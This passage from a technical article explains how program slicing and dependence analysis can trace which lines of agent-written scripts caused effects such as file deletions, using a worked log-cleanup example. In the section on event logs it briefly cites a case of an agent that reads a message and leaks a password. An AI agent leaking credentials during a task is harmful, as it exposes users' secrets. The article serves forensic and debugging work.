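# Program slicing and symbolic execution applied to code written by AI agents

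## Agents that act by writing code, and the question of which statements caused an effect

An AI agent is a software system that lets a language model act on a computer, for example by reading files, querying a database or sending mail. In many agents, the model acts by writing a short program, which the agent then runs. The changes that program makes to files, mailboxes or databases are the agent's actions. When one of those changes is unwelcome, someone has to find out why it happened, and the program may be only minutes old, with no human author to ask.

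Software engineers have long had methods for such questions. Program slicing identifies the statements in a program that affect a chosen value or action. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of concrete inputs to learn which inputs lead to which behaviour. Neither method explains why the code was written. An agent's code can be traced to the prompt that the model was responding to, and a full explanation of what the agent did has to include that prompt.

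### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, alternates between querying a model and running tools. The agent assembles a prompt from a list of items, each with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority). The list contains general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may request, a description of the sandbox that restricts shell commands, instructions collected from the user's files, the current working directory, and finally the user's message. The model then returns either a request for a tool call, such as a shell command, or a closing message, which ends the cycle. If the model requests a call, the agent runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

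Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, write the growth of the prompt as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i \,\|\, \Phi(\theta_i, m_i, u_i) \,\|\, o_i$$

Here H_i is everything the model receives at its i-th invocation, θ_i is its intermediate reasoning, m_i is its message, u_i is its tool calls, and o_i is the results of those calls; Φ puts the model's output into the format of the conversation, and ‖ concatenates text. So when the model writes a script at step nine, its input includes every command and output from the previous eight steps. In most of the configurations that Yuan and colleagues measured, agents averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task. Very long runs are different because, as Bolin explains, Codex replaces the list with a shorter one once a conversation passes a length limit. The shorter list includes an encrypted item, so a person tracing the run can't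 read part of what the model received.

A *code action* is a program or command that the model writes in this loop and the agent then runs to act. The main alternative is the single structured tool call. *Code Mode*, a post by Varda and Pai on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, describes how such a call works. The model emits a special marker, then a small message in JSON (a plain-text data format) containing a tool's name and arguments, then a closing marker. The surrounding software parses the message, invokes the tool and feeds the result back. Each call performs one operation on arguments that the model has already fixed.

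Suppose the job is to delete old log files. With structured calls, the model would request a listing with dates, read it, pick out the files that are too old, and issue a delete call for each. The comparison between a file's age and the limit takes place inside the model. With a code action, the model writes the comparison down once and an interpreter carries it out for every file. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* presents this mainly as a saving of time and tokens, the units of text that a model processes, because the agent need not wait for the model to evaluate an if-statement. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools.)

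This change mostly makes effects easier to trace, because a condition that would have been computed inside a neural network is now a line of text that ordinary program analysis can handle. But the model writes the rule before it has seen the files, and which files the script deletes depends on values it reads as it runs. A person who approves the script has therefore not approved any particular list of deletions. This may be why OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the documentation for a feature that runs model-written JavaScript, recommends direct calls by default for writes and other actions that need approval.

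### How common code actions are in 2026

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed Python as the single format for an agent's actions and gave the idea its usual name, CodeAct. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, the best of the 17 models tested solved 74.4% with Python actions, against 53.7% with plain-text calls and 52.4% with JSON, and took about two fewer turns. When each task needed just one call, Python did about as well as the other formats or somewhat better for most models. The larger gain on multi-tool tasks therefore seems to come from the loops, conditions and stored values that code adds to a bare call. Newer models have replaced all 17, so the percentages are out of date.

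Vendors adopted the idea in late 2025. Cloudflare's Code Mode converts an agent's tools into a programming interface and gives the model a single tool that runs TypeScript. Anthropic's post followed within weeks and included an example in which token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000. A later Cloudflare post by Carey, also titled *Code Mode*, describes putting more than 2,500 operations of the company's interface behind two tools that accept JavaScript. Cloudflare's developer documentation credits CodeAct as the inspiration and still labels its package experimental. Some code actions now happen without anyone requesting them. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* announced search tools that automatically write and run code to filter results, and according to Anthropic's platform documentation, the newer versions of web search run from inside code execution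 by default.

The best usage figures come from programmers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. Of about two million tool calls, more than 45% were shell commands and 1.4% went to tools that users had installed through MCP. The shell share could be quite different elsewhere, because these developers work on open-source projects and opted into public logging, and about 16% of the sessions come from the logging company's own repository. The share also counts a directory listing the same as a forty-line script.

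*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examined the commands agents wrote for two sets of simulated office tasks. When agents had only a shell, 94% of calls in the first set and 97% in the second combined commands or ran to several lines, and 28% and 68%, respectively, contained markers of loops or conditions. In the second set, most of those markers were inside embedded programs or quoted text, so an analyser that parses only shell syntax would miss them.

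Whether code makes agents better is less settled than vendors' posts suggest. Varda and Pai argue that models are better at writing code that calls tools than at calling the tools directly, because they saw much more code in training. In tests by Mak and colleagues, agents with only a shell beat agents with structured tools by 22 to 25 percentage points on one benchmark and 5 to 7 on the other. But when agents wrote programs that could use only those structured tools, as Varda and Pai describe, scores rose in only one of four comparisons, though token use fell in all four. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) report similar results for coding agents in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* Making code execution the only tool hardly changed success rates, and costs were lower or statistically tied in three of four settings. Lower cost alone is probably enough to keep code actions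 common. Research on the scripts has lagged behind their use, and the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the code that agents create for themselves during a task as relatively underexplored.

### An example script

This example is invented and small enough to check by hand. An agent on a company server receives input with three *prompt spans*, which are marked parts of that input, such as the user's request or one retrieved document.

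- P1, the user's request: delete logs older than 30 days and mail a summary.
- P2, a retrieved runbook (a page of operating instructions): staging keeps logs for seven days. "Staging" is a server for trying out software before release.
- P3, a style guide: name the threshold "cutoff".

The model writes this script, shown without its import lines, and the agent runs it.

```
 1  cfg = json.load(open("retention.json"))
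 2  days = cfg["days"]
 3  root = "/srv/app/logs"
 4  if cfg["env"] == "staging":
 5      days = 7
 6  cutoff = time.time() - days * 86400
 7  freed = 0
 8  for p in glob.glob(root + "/*.log"):
 9      if cutoff > os.path.getmtime(p):
10          freed += os.path.getsize(p)
11          os.remove(p)
12  send_mail("ops@example.com", f"freed {freed} bytes")
```

The file retention.json holds days = 30 and env = "staging", so line 2 sets the limit to 30 days, the test at line 4 succeeds, and line 5 lowers the limit to 7. Line 6 subtracts 7 days (7 × 86,400 seconds) from the current time to get the cutoff. The loop at line 8 goes through the log files, and line 9 compares each file's last modification time with the cutoff. One log was last modified ten days ago, which is before the cutoff, so line 11 deletes it.

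An *effect* is a change outside the program, such as a deleted file, a sent message or a database write. Only lines 11 and 12 of the script can have effects; setting days to 7 just changes the program's own memory. The user had asked for logs older than 30 days to be deleted, so the effect to explain is the deletion of the ten-day-old log.

### Two questions in one

Explaining why the agent deleted that log means finding which statements in the script determined the deletion, and which prompt spans determined that the model wrote those statements. These questions need different methods. Python's rules determine what line 5 does, and it does the same thing every time given the same inputs. No such rules connect prompt span P2 to line 5, and the model might have written a script without that line on another attempt with the same prompt.

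A system log records which process deleted a file and when, but it does not record the condition in the script that allowed the deletion or the text that led the model to write that condition.

Agent platforms keep richer records. In OpenAI's documented scheme, the response contains the generated program, and every tool call made from inside it carries the program's identifier. An investigator can therefore trace the deletion to the right script, but not to a line in it. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) describe a more general problem with event logs, which is that someone has to choose in advance what counts as an event. Their example is an agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a reply. If the log covers only reading and sending mail, the run looks faultless. They also observe that an agent may write or revise its own code during a run, so the code to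 be analyzed may not exist beforehand. In practice, the agent has to save each script when it runs, together with the prompt that produced it.

### Data dependence and control dependence

Two relations between statements carry most of the analysis. One statement has a *data dependence* on another if it uses a value that the other has set: line 6 uses days, which line 2 or line 5 has set. A statement has a *control dependence* on another if the other's outcome decides whether it runs, as the test at line 4 decides for line 5. The script's direct dependences are these:

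| Line | Data dependence on | Control dependence on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | none | none |
| 4 | 1 | none |
| 5 | none | 4 |
| 6 | 2, 5 | none |
| 7 | none | none |
| 8 | 3 | none |
| 9 | 6, 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| 11 | 8 | 9 |
| 12 | 7, 10 | none |

Line 10 appears in its own row because each pass through the loop adds to the total from the previous pass. The table covers only variables. It leaves out the loop header's dependence on itself, and also exceptions, such as the error line 10 would raise if another process had already removed the file.

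The deletion at line 11 uses no value derived from `days`. Its only data dependence is on line 8, which supplies the path `p`, and the seven-day limit affects it only through the test at line 9. Anyone who followed copied values and ignored control dependence would conclude that the retention period had nothing to do with the deletion.

### Could affect, did affect, would have changed

People say that a statement "caused" an effect and mean at least three different things.

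A statement *could affect* the deletion if it does so in some possible run. Static slicing, which examines the code without running it, looks for these statements. Lines 1 to 6, 8 and 9 all qualify. Line 2 qualifies because it sets the limit on a production server, where the test at line 4 fails. Lines 7, 10 and 12 don't qualify because they only count bytes and report them.

A narrower relation includes only the statements that *did affect* the deletion in the actual run. This excludes line 2, which ran, because line 5 overwrote its value before any other line used it. Lines 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 remain. Dynamic slicing finds such sets from a recorded run.

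We can only say what would have changed the outcome once we specify an alternative. If env had been "production", the limit would have stayed at 30 days and the log would have survived. If retention.json had held 90 days instead of 30, the log would still have been deleted. Changing the 7 in line 5 to 9 would not have saved the log, but changing it to 14 would have. Symbolic execution can search for such alternatives systematically.

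A statement can affect an outcome even if removing it would not have changed that outcome, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose retention.json had held days = 5. Line 5 would still have affected the deletion by supplying the limit, but without line 5 the limit would have been 5 days and the script would have deleted the log anyway. Now suppose instead that the script runs with env = "production" and keeps the log. Line 5 never runs, so the limit comes from line 2. A list of the statements whose values reached the comparison would omit line 4, although a different result there would have led the script to delete the log.

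The same distinctions apply to the prompt. P3 very likely affected the text of lines 6 and 9, where the name "cutoff" appears, but the script would have deleted the same files with another name there. Only P2 contains the seven-day figure, so it is the likely source of lines 4 and 5. The model could also have learned in training to use seven days for staging servers. Prompt attribution, which scores each span's influence on a given part of the output, is a way to test whether P2 was responsible. The figure of 30 in P1, the user's request, appears nowhere in the script, which takes the number from retention.json. Without P1, however, the model would have had no reason to write a script that deletes logs. The request is therefore a cause of the deletion in a broad sense, but it doesn't explain why the script deleted a log that was only ten days old.

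## Finding the statements that could affect an action: static slicing

Static slicing starts from one point in a program and follows dependences backward to every statement that could affect it. It needs only the script's text, so an investigator can use it without a recording of the run, or before the script has run. The result covers every possible run, not just the one that deleted the ten-day-old log.

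### Choosing the slicing criterion

A *slicing criterion* specifies a program point and the values there that someone wants to explain. To explain an effect, the criterion should cover the call that produces it, the call's arguments, and whether the call runs. Here the call is `os.remove` at line 11, and its only argument is `p`. It is easy to leave out whether the call runs, as the original definition of slicing shows.

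Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, introduced slicing as something experienced programmers already did when they read code. Weiser (1984), in a journal article also called *Program Slicing*, defined a criterion as a pair (i, V), where i is a statement and V is a set of variables. Let T be the record of a run of program P: the list of statements executed, each with the values of all variables just before it. The projection of T keeps only the entries for statement i, and in those entries only the values of V. A slice is any runnable program S that meets two conditions:

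- Deleting zero or more statements from P gives S.
- Whenever P halts on an input with record T, S also halts on that input, with a record T′ such that

$$\mathrm{Proj}_{(i,V)}(T) = \mathrm{Proj}_{(i',V)}(T')$$

Here i′ is i itself if S still contains it, and otherwise the nearest later statement that S does contain.

The problem arises because S can omit statement i. One of Weiser's examples slices on a variable X at a statement inside an else-branch. The resulting program just reads X and ends, without the IF that decides whether the statement runs. Similarly, for `p` at line 11, Weiser's algorithm returns lines 3 and 8, which produce the file's path, but no lines about the file's age.

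*Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (Horwitz, Reps and Binkley, 1990) starts a slice from the graph node that represents the statement, so the slice includes whatever controls whether that statement runs. This method can slice only on variables that the statement sets or uses, but that limit doesn't matter here because `p` is the only variable line 11 uses.

Some scripts delete files in several places. The usual approach, described in Binkley and Gallagher's *Program Slicing*, is to slice from each deletion call and take the union of the results. *Unions of Slices are not Slices*, by De Lucia, Harman and colleagues, points out that this is valid for static slices computed from dependence graphs but not for every kind of slice. For instance, the union of two dynamic slices is not always a valid dynamic slice.

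### Building the dependence graph

The next step is to draw a control-flow graph, which has a node for each statement and an edge wherever execution can pass from one statement to another. The analyst also lists the variables each statement sets and uses. For the cleanup script:

| Line | Sets | Uses | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cfg | none | 2 |
| 2 | days | cfg | 3 |
| 3 | root | none | 4 |
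| 4 | none | cfg | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | days | none | 6 |
| 6 | cutoff | days | 7 |
| 7 | freed | none | 8 |
| 8 | p | root | 9 or 12 |
| 9 | none | cutoff, p | 10 or 8 |
| 10 | freed | freed, p | 11 |
| 11 | none | p | 8 |
| 12 | none | freed | end |

Data dependences follow from this table. The graph gets an edge between statements a and b when a sets a variable that b uses and execution can get from a to b without passing another statement that sets the same variable. Line 5's value of `days` reaches line 6 directly, and line 2's value reaches it whenever execution skips line 5, so line 6 gets two edges.

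For programs built only from ifs and loops, Horwitz and colleagues read control dependences off the nesting: a statement depends on the test immediately around it. Scripts that can stop early need a more general rule. Suppose the model had added a safety check before line 8:

```
if not os.path.exists("/srv/app/cleanup-ok"):
    sys.exit()
```

The safety check decides whether the deletion happens, even though the deletion is not nested inside it. Under Weiser's rule, a branch influences every statement that can run after it and before the nearest later point that all paths to the end of the program must pass through. For line 4, that point is line 6, so line 4 influences only line 5. For the safety check, that point is the end of the program, so the check influences everything after it, including line 11.

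The *dependence graph* has statements as its nodes and data and control dependences as its edges. The earlier table of direct dependences for the cleanup script lists the edges of that script's graph.

### Working backward from line 11

The slice from a node s of a dependence graph G is the set of all nodes from which some chain of edges leads to s:

$$V(G/s) = \{\, w \in V(G) : w \rightarrow^{*} s \,\}$$

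The algorithm for computing the slice keeps a list of statements to examine, starting with s. It repeatedly takes a statement off the list, marks it, and adds every statement it directly depends on that isn't already marked or on the list, until the list is empty. This visits each node and edge of the graph at most once, so the running time is at most proportional to the graph's size.

Line 11 has a data dependence on line 8 and a control dependence on line 9, so both go on the list. Line 8 depends on line 3, which depends on nothing. Line 9 depends on line 6, which depends on lines 2 and 5. Line 2 depends on line 1, and line 5 depends on line 4, which depends on line 1. The slice is lines 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 11, or nine of the twelve.

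Deleting lines 7, 10 and 12 leaves a working script that removes the same logs but sends no mail. A slice from line 12 contains every line except line 11. The script adds up file sizes before each deletion, so the figure in the mail doesn't depend on the deletions.

Exceptions change both slices. If `os.path.getsize` fails at line 10, the script stops before it reaches line 11, so line 11 has a control dependence on line 10. Line 10 also uses `freed`, which line 7 sets. With exceptions included, the slice for the deletion grows to eleven of the twelve lines and excludes only the mail. The slice for the mail grows to all twelve, because the script would not send the mail if the deletion failed.

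Almost any line of Python can raise an exception, so a slicer that models every possible exception will include most of what runs before the effect. *Thin Slicing* (Sridharan, Fink and Bodík, 2007) describes the same problem in Java, where one statement that might throw an exception can add control dependences to many others. A sensible compromise is to compute the slice with and without exceptions and label the lines that matter only if something fails. In the cleanup script those are lines 7 and 10, and they matter very little. If line 10 fails, the most likely reason is that the file no longer exists, and then line 11 would fail too.

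### Why no algorithm always finds the smallest slice

Each of the nine lines matters on some input, so the slice for line 11 can't be any smaller. Weiser proved that no algorithm can find the smallest slice for every program. The proof uses a program that reads x and then branches. One branch performs an arbitrary computation that doesn't involve x and then sets x to 1, while the other sets x to 2. The program then writes x. The smallest slice for the final value contains the statement that sets x to 1 only if the arbitrary computation can finish. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore determine whether any given computation halts, which is impossible.

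Practical slicers compute an *over-approximation*, which includes every true dependence but may also include false ones. False ones can arise even when every edge is correct. In another of Weiser's examples, each pass of a loop sets either X to 1 or Y to 2, and the program ends by writing X + Y. An early constant can affect which branch runs, but only after the loop has taken both branches once. By then X is 1 and Y is 2, so the sum stays 3 whichever branch runs next. Changing the constant therefore can never change the output, even though a chain of real dependences links them.

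If the graph is complete, an investigator can rule out any line outside the static slice as a cause of the effect, but a line inside the slice may still be irrelevant.

### Scripts that define functions

Longer scripts often define helper functions, and a simple backward search through them can include irrelevant statements. Suppose a script defines `days_ago(n)`, which turns a number of days into a timestamp, and calls it once to get the cutoff for deletion and once to date the heading of the mail. A search backward from the deletion enters the function through its result and reaches the parameter `n`. From there, edges lead to both calls, so the search also picks up the number used for the heading. That number can't affect the deletion, because in a real run a function returns only to the call that entered it.

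Weiser's method for slicing programs with procedures can include statements that don't affect the chosen variable. Horwitz and colleagues demonstrate this on a small program that adds the integers from 1 to 10. Slicing for the loop counter returns the whole program, including the code that computes the running total, which has no influence on the counter.

Their solution uses a larger graph and a two-pass search. Each function gets its own dependence graph. At every call, extra nodes represent the values passed in and out, and edges connect them to matching nodes at the function's entry and exit. More edges run directly from a call's inputs to its outputs wherever anything inside the function makes the output depend on the input. These direct edges let the search move across a call without entering the function.

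1. The first pass starts at the criterion and moves backward, within the function that contains it and up into the functions that call it. When it meets a call to some other function, it steps across.
2. The second pass starts from everything marked so far and moves down into the functions that were stepped across. It never goes back up to a caller.

In the example, the first pass steps across the call that computes the cutoff and marks the number of days passed to it. The second pass enters `days_ago` and marks its body, but cannot continue from there to the call for the heading. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the graph, and the same graph can be used for any number of slices. The slice may not run as a program, because it can include two calls to the same function that are missing different arguments, but this matters little to someone who only wants to know which lines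 to read.

### How large slices are in practice

*An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) computed all slices of 43 programs, the largest of which had 136,000 lines. With the most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. Slices were 50% larger when the slicer ignored which call a function returns to, the mistake that the two-pass method avoids.

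The cleanup script's slice is nine lines, three-quarters of the script. Slices of other agent scripts may often be similarly large in proportion, since a script written for one job contains little unrelated code. Nine lines are easy to read, but a slice containing a third of a 100,000-line program is too long for anyone to read, so Sridharan and colleagues proposed a narrower kind of slice.

A *thin slice* contains only the statements that compute or copy the value of interest. It leaves out control dependences and the statements that explain how two references came to point to the same object. For example, if a program stores a list in a dictionary and later retrieves the list to read an element, the thin slice for that element leaves out the code that stored the list. In simulations of a person working through slices of Java programs, ordinary slicing required 3.3 times as many inspections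 as thin slicing to reach the needed statements in debugging tasks, and 9.4 times as many in program-understanding tasks.

The thin slice for `p` at line 11 is lines 3, 8 and 11. It shows where the path came from but omits the seven-day limit. Sridharan and colleagues let the user expand a thin slice on demand, and two expansions are enough here. A thin slice from the test at line 9 adds lines 1, 2, 5 and 6, and asking what controls line 5 adds line 4. They found that the relevant control dependences are usually near the thin slice in the source code, as lines 4 and 9 are here. But their savings come from tasks where the programmer mostly needed to see how values were copied and computed. When an agent deletes the wrong file, the file name is often correct and the fault is in the condition, so an investigator should expand the conditions from the start.

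### Dynamic Python and shared data

The accuracy of the slice for line 11 depends on the graph, and several patterns common in agent-written code make graphs incomplete or too large. One is choosing at run time which function to call. If line 11 read `getattr(os, cfg["op"])(p)`, the name of the operation would come from retention.json. The script's text would not show that the call is a deletion, so a search for deletion calls would miss line 11, the slicing criterion. Code that runs text through `exec`, or replaces a library function while the script is running, causes similar problems. A slicer must either assume that such a call could do anything, which makes slices very large, or ignore the possibility, in which case a line missing from the slice could still affect the deletion.

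Aliasing, where two names refer to the same data, is more common and easier to overlook. Suppose the script contained these lines after line 1:

```
limits = cfg
limits["days"] = 7
```

In Python, `limits` and `cfg` now refer to the same dictionary, so line 2 reads 7. A slicer that matches variables by name would miss the dependence. Horwitz and colleagues give two ways to handle aliases in function parameters. The first needs less computation. It adds a data dependence whenever two names might refer to the same storage, and assumes a write through a possible alias may or may not replace an earlier value. The resulting slice misses nothing, but in their small example it grows to the entire program, including an assignment and a test that have no effect on the output. The second is more precise and makes a separate copy of each function for every pattern of aliases. In the worst case, the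 computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Containers can also add irrelevant statements to a slice. *Program Slicing Techniques and Its Applications* (Sasirekha, Robert and Hemalatha, 2011) notes that static slicing treats a write to one element of an array as a write to the whole array. A slicer that handles dictionaries this way would include `cfg["comment"] = "ok"` in the slice for the deletion, although the script never reads that entry again.

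### Library calls without source code

The cleanup script does most of its work through library functions such as `glob.glob` and `os.path.getmtime`. A slicer usually replaces the code inside such a call with a *data-flow summary*, which lists the inputs that can reach the call's output. Without a summary, it has to make a worst-case assumption. Weiser assumes that an unknown routine may read and change every external variable. Horwitz and colleagues likewise connect every input of a missing procedure to every output, but add that precise summaries for library procedures can replace this assumption.

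The assumption changes the slice even in twelve lines of code. If `os.path.getsize` might change the file system, line 10 might affect the result of line 11, so lines 10 and 7 enter the slice again, this time without an exception being raised. A summary stating that `getsize` only reads the file system lets the slicer remove them.

Someone has to write these summaries, and an incorrect one removes true dependences without warning. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) use a language model to write the summaries and conventional program analysis to check them. Their summaries describe taint, a mark that an analysis puts on data from a chosen source and on anything the program derives from that data. A summary is sound if it includes every flow that could occur.

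The paper illustrates the check on a Go function that takes a web request and a logger, parses the request, logs it and returns an error value. The model's summary lists one flow, from the request to the logger. The summary is sound only if three other flows are impossible: request to error value, logger to error value, and logger to request. The checker tries to rule them out with analyses that need little computation before using heavier ones. The error value is always a constant, which rules out the two flows into it. For the flow from logger to request, the checker examines the function's body, works out how permissive the summaries of the functions it calls can be while still ruling out the flow, and checks those summaries the same way. It finishes by showing that the logging function never modifies the request, without having analysed taint inside the complicated parsing code.

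Kishor and colleagues generated 97 summaries for six large Go codebases and proved them sound for 93% of the methods covered. With the summaries, they proved nine security properties on which the same analysis had previously run out of time, with no additional false alarms.

The proofs ignore *implicit flows*, in which a value affects the result by determining which branch runs, without being copied. This matters for tracing deletions. In the Go example, the contents of the request decide which constant the function returns, yet the checker accepts that nothing flows from the request to the result. It would likewise accept a summary of a function `should_delete(path, days)` that lists no flow from `days` to the answer, if the function returns True from one branch and False from another. A slicer using that summary would leave the retention limit out of the slice. Anyone adapting the approach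 to agents' scripts would have to add control dependences to the summaries. The proofs also assume that programs don't use reflection (code that inspects or alters the program itself), and one of the lightweight analyses relies on Go's declared types, so Python would probably yield fewer easy proofs.

### Shell commands inside scripts

A model could replace the loop in the cleanup script with one shell command:

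```
subprocess.run(f"find {root} -maxdepth 1 -name '*.log' "
               f"-mtime +{days} -delete", shell=True)
```

A Python slicer treats this as a call with a string argument. The string uses `root` and `days`, so the slice correctly contains lines 1 to 5 and the call itself. But the comparison of ages is now inside the string, where the slicer can't separate it from the deletion. A search for deletion functions would also miss the call unless the tool had a rule for `find`, which deletes files when given `-delete` and otherwise only lists them.

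To go further, a slicer has to parse the string as a program in another language. This is feasible when the text is fixed, but when the script builds the command from variables, their contents can change its structure. For example, a semicolon in a directory name would start a second command. Shell programs also have their own kinds of dependence, such as a pipe, which carries one command's output into the next, and `&&`, which runs a command only if the previous one succeeded. Each command is an external program that needs its own summary, which changes with the command's options.

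Statements can also depend on each other through files. If a script runs a shell command that rewrites retention.json before line 1 loads the file, the command determines the limit even though no variable connects the two statements. Treating the whole file system as one variable catches this dependence, but it also makes every call that reads a file depend on every earlier call that might have written one. A better compromise is to track individual paths where they are explicit in the script and use the single variable elsewhere. These cases are not rare, given how many of the shell commands counted by Mak and colleagues contained embedded programs.

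### Dependence analysis of agents' own source code

The largest application of dependence analysis to agents so far concerns the programs that people write to build agents, rather than the scripts those agents write. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a tool that finds operations that could be security-sensitive, such as running commands or writing files, and searches backward from each for a source that an agent or outsider could influence. Cui argues that a reviewer learns little from knowing that a program runs commands, because one program may pass an agent's text straight to the command while another first overwrites it with a constant.

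Across 67 repositories with 37,542 source files, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 such operations in 50.8 minutes on a laptop, including the time to build a small graph for each. It found evidence of a dependence on a relevant source for 9,821 of them, or 41.15%. The rate varied widely with the kind of operation:

| Operation | Share with dependence evidence |
|---|---|
| Writing files | 84.14% |
| Reading files | 65.28% |
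| Calling external tools | 11.28% |
| Controlling a browser | 1.87% |

The remaining 59% may still depend on agents' input, because AgentSecGraph can miss dependences. It traces Python only locally, through parameters, assignments and reassignments, and does not analyse whole programs or follow aliases. Its tracing of JavaScript and TypeScript is weaker still. Cui warns that reflection and functions registered at run time can hide dependences, presents the percentages as descriptions of the tool and the collection, and does not estimate how many dependences the tool missed. The low figures for browsers and external tools may therefore reflect how those calls are written as much as what influences them.

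The tracing also begins with the values an operation uses. On line 11 of the cleanup script, it would follow the path `p`. AgentSecGraph records conditions separately, as possible guards, and looks for protections such as allowlists, authentication checks and path restrictions. It found possible guards for 12.88% of all operations and 51.29% of file deletions. It might not count a test of a file's age as a guard, because such a test is an ordinary business rule, so explaining a deletion would still require a full slice.

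### Slices predicted by language models

Some researchers ask a language model for the slice instead of building a dependence graph. *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (Shahandashti, Mohajer and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 100 short Java programs. The best, GPT-4o, reached 60.84% accuracy on static slices. Complex control flow caused the most failures, and errors occurred most often at variable declarations and assignments. Far stronger models have since replaced all four.

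*SLICEMATE* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides slicing among three agents. The first proposes a slice and widens its search through the functions the slice calls, the second looks for missing or irrelevant statements, and the third repairs the slice. Chang and colleagues tested the system on 2,200 Java and Python programs of 5 to 8,577 lines, for which people had marked the correct slices by hand. It was up to 22% more accurate than the best competing tool, and up to 63.1% more accurate on large programs, where a slice cost about 15 US cents.

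He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLICEFORMER*, instead train a small model to follow data dependences. In one exercise, the model learns which statements can swap places without changing the flow of data. In another, it fills in hidden code that shows where a variable's value came from and where it goes next. While the model writes a slice, a filter blocks any token that doesn't occur in the original program and discards statements that make the slice's structure less like the original's. In tests on Java and Python, He and colleagues report 6.4% and 21.9% more slices that exactly match the correct answer than earlier methods produced.

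Their examples of errors by unfiltered models include a slice with two irrelevant assignments, one with an invented name in place of a variable, and one with an expression repeated until it is meaningless. The filter prevents invented names, but the model can still choose the wrong statements from the original program. For an investigator, a missing statement is the worst of these errors because nothing in the slice shows that it is missing. If a model left line 4 out of the cleanup script's slice, the remaining lines would still look like a plausible explanation, with the script setting a limit of seven days and deleting older files, but they wouldn't show that the limit applies only to staging servers.

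A slice predicted by a language model may omit relevant statements, so a statement's absence from it doesn't guarantee that the statement can't affect the action. SliceMate's checking agent doesn't restore that guarantee, because it is also a language model. A dependence graph would reveal omissions, but anyone who has the graph can quickly compute the slice from it.

The usual arguments for predicted slices are also weaker for agents' scripts than for software in general. Chang and colleagues emphasize programs too large for conventional tools and code too incomplete to parse, but a script that an agent has just run is usually short, and it was complete enough to run. It is harder to determine what the script's library calls and shell commands do. Language models may help more by drafting summaries of those calls for a separate program to check, as Kishor and colleagues do for Go.

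## Finding the statements that mattered in one run: dynamic slicing

Dynamic slicing starts from a record of one run and keeps only the statements that affected that run's outcome. For the deletion in the staging run, it drops line 2, which the static slice includes.

### Recording the run and walking back

*Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) introduced the method for debugging, where a programmer usually has one failing run to explain. The slicing criterion consists of the program's input, one particular execution of a statement, and the variables of interest at that moment. Specifying the execution matters in loops. Line 11 runs once for every log it deletes, and the investigator wants to explain one deletion.

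The recording lists each statement as it executes, with what it reads and writes. Suppose the log directory holds two files: new.log, which last changed two days ago, and old.log, the ten-day-old log. The staging run then has 15 steps:

| Step | Line | Reads | Writes or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | retention.json | cfg |
| 2 | 2 | cfg["days"] | days = 30 |
| 3 | 3 | none | root |
| 4 | 4 | cfg["env"] | true |
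| 5 | 5 | none | days = 7 |
| 6 | 6 | days, the clock | cutoff |
| 7 | 7 | none | freed = 0 |
| 8 | 8 | root, the directory | p = new.log |
| 9 | 9 | cutoff, p, the file's date | false |
| 10 | 8 | root, the directory | p = old.log |
| 11 | 9 | cutoff, p, the file's date | true |
| 12 | 10 | freed, p, the file's size | freed |
| 13 | 11 | p | deletes old.log |
| 14 | 8 | root, the directory | no more files |
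| 15 | 12 | freed | sends the mail |

Let U(t) be the set of variables that step t reads, and D(t) the set that it writes. Step t has a data dependence on an earlier step s if s was the last step to write some variable that t reads:

$$\exists\, v \in D(s) \cap U(t) \ \text{ such that } \ v \notin D(k) \ \text{ for all } s < k < t$$

Step t has a control dependence on the test whose outcome caused it to run. The slicer starts at step 13, follows both kinds of dependence backward, and collects every step it reaches.

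Step 13 used the path that step 10 wrote, and it ran because the test at step 11 was true. Step 11 used the cutoff from step 6. Step 6 used `days`, which step 5 was the last to write, so the walk never reaches step 2. Step 5 ran because of the test at step 4, which used the settings from step 1. Step 10 used `root` from step 3. It also continued the loop that step 8 began, but that adds no line to the slice. The slice is lines 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 11. Like the earlier table of dependences, it ignores exceptions.

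Recording actual reads and writes also removes some of the guesswork in static slicing. If `limits` and `cfg` refer to the same dictionary, the recording shows a write through one name and a read through the other at the same place in memory. If the script chooses a function with `getattr`, the recording shows which function ran. Korel and Laski treat every array element as a separate variable, so a write to `cfg["comment"]` no longer appears to affect `cfg["days"]`. Their example is a 15-instruction sorting program run on two numbers already in order. The static slice for the sorted array is the whole program, but the dynamic slice for the second element contains only the input and output instructions, because the sort never moved that number.

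### One node for each execution

For the staging run, it is not enough to remove the statements that did not run from the static dependence graph and slice what remains. All twelve lines ran, so this method returns the static slice, including line 2.

Agrawal and Horgan (1990), in another paper called *Dynamic Program Slicing*, compare this shortcut with three more careful methods. One keeps only the edges that the run actually used. Line 6 took its value from line 5, so the edge from line 2 disappears. This is exact for programs without loops, but in a loop the same statement can get its values from different places on different passes. Suppose the model had given audit logs a longer limit:

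```
for p in glob.glob(root + "/*.log"):
    limit = days
    if "audit" in p:
        limit = 365
    if time.time() - limit * 86400 > os.path.getmtime(p):
        os.remove(p)
```

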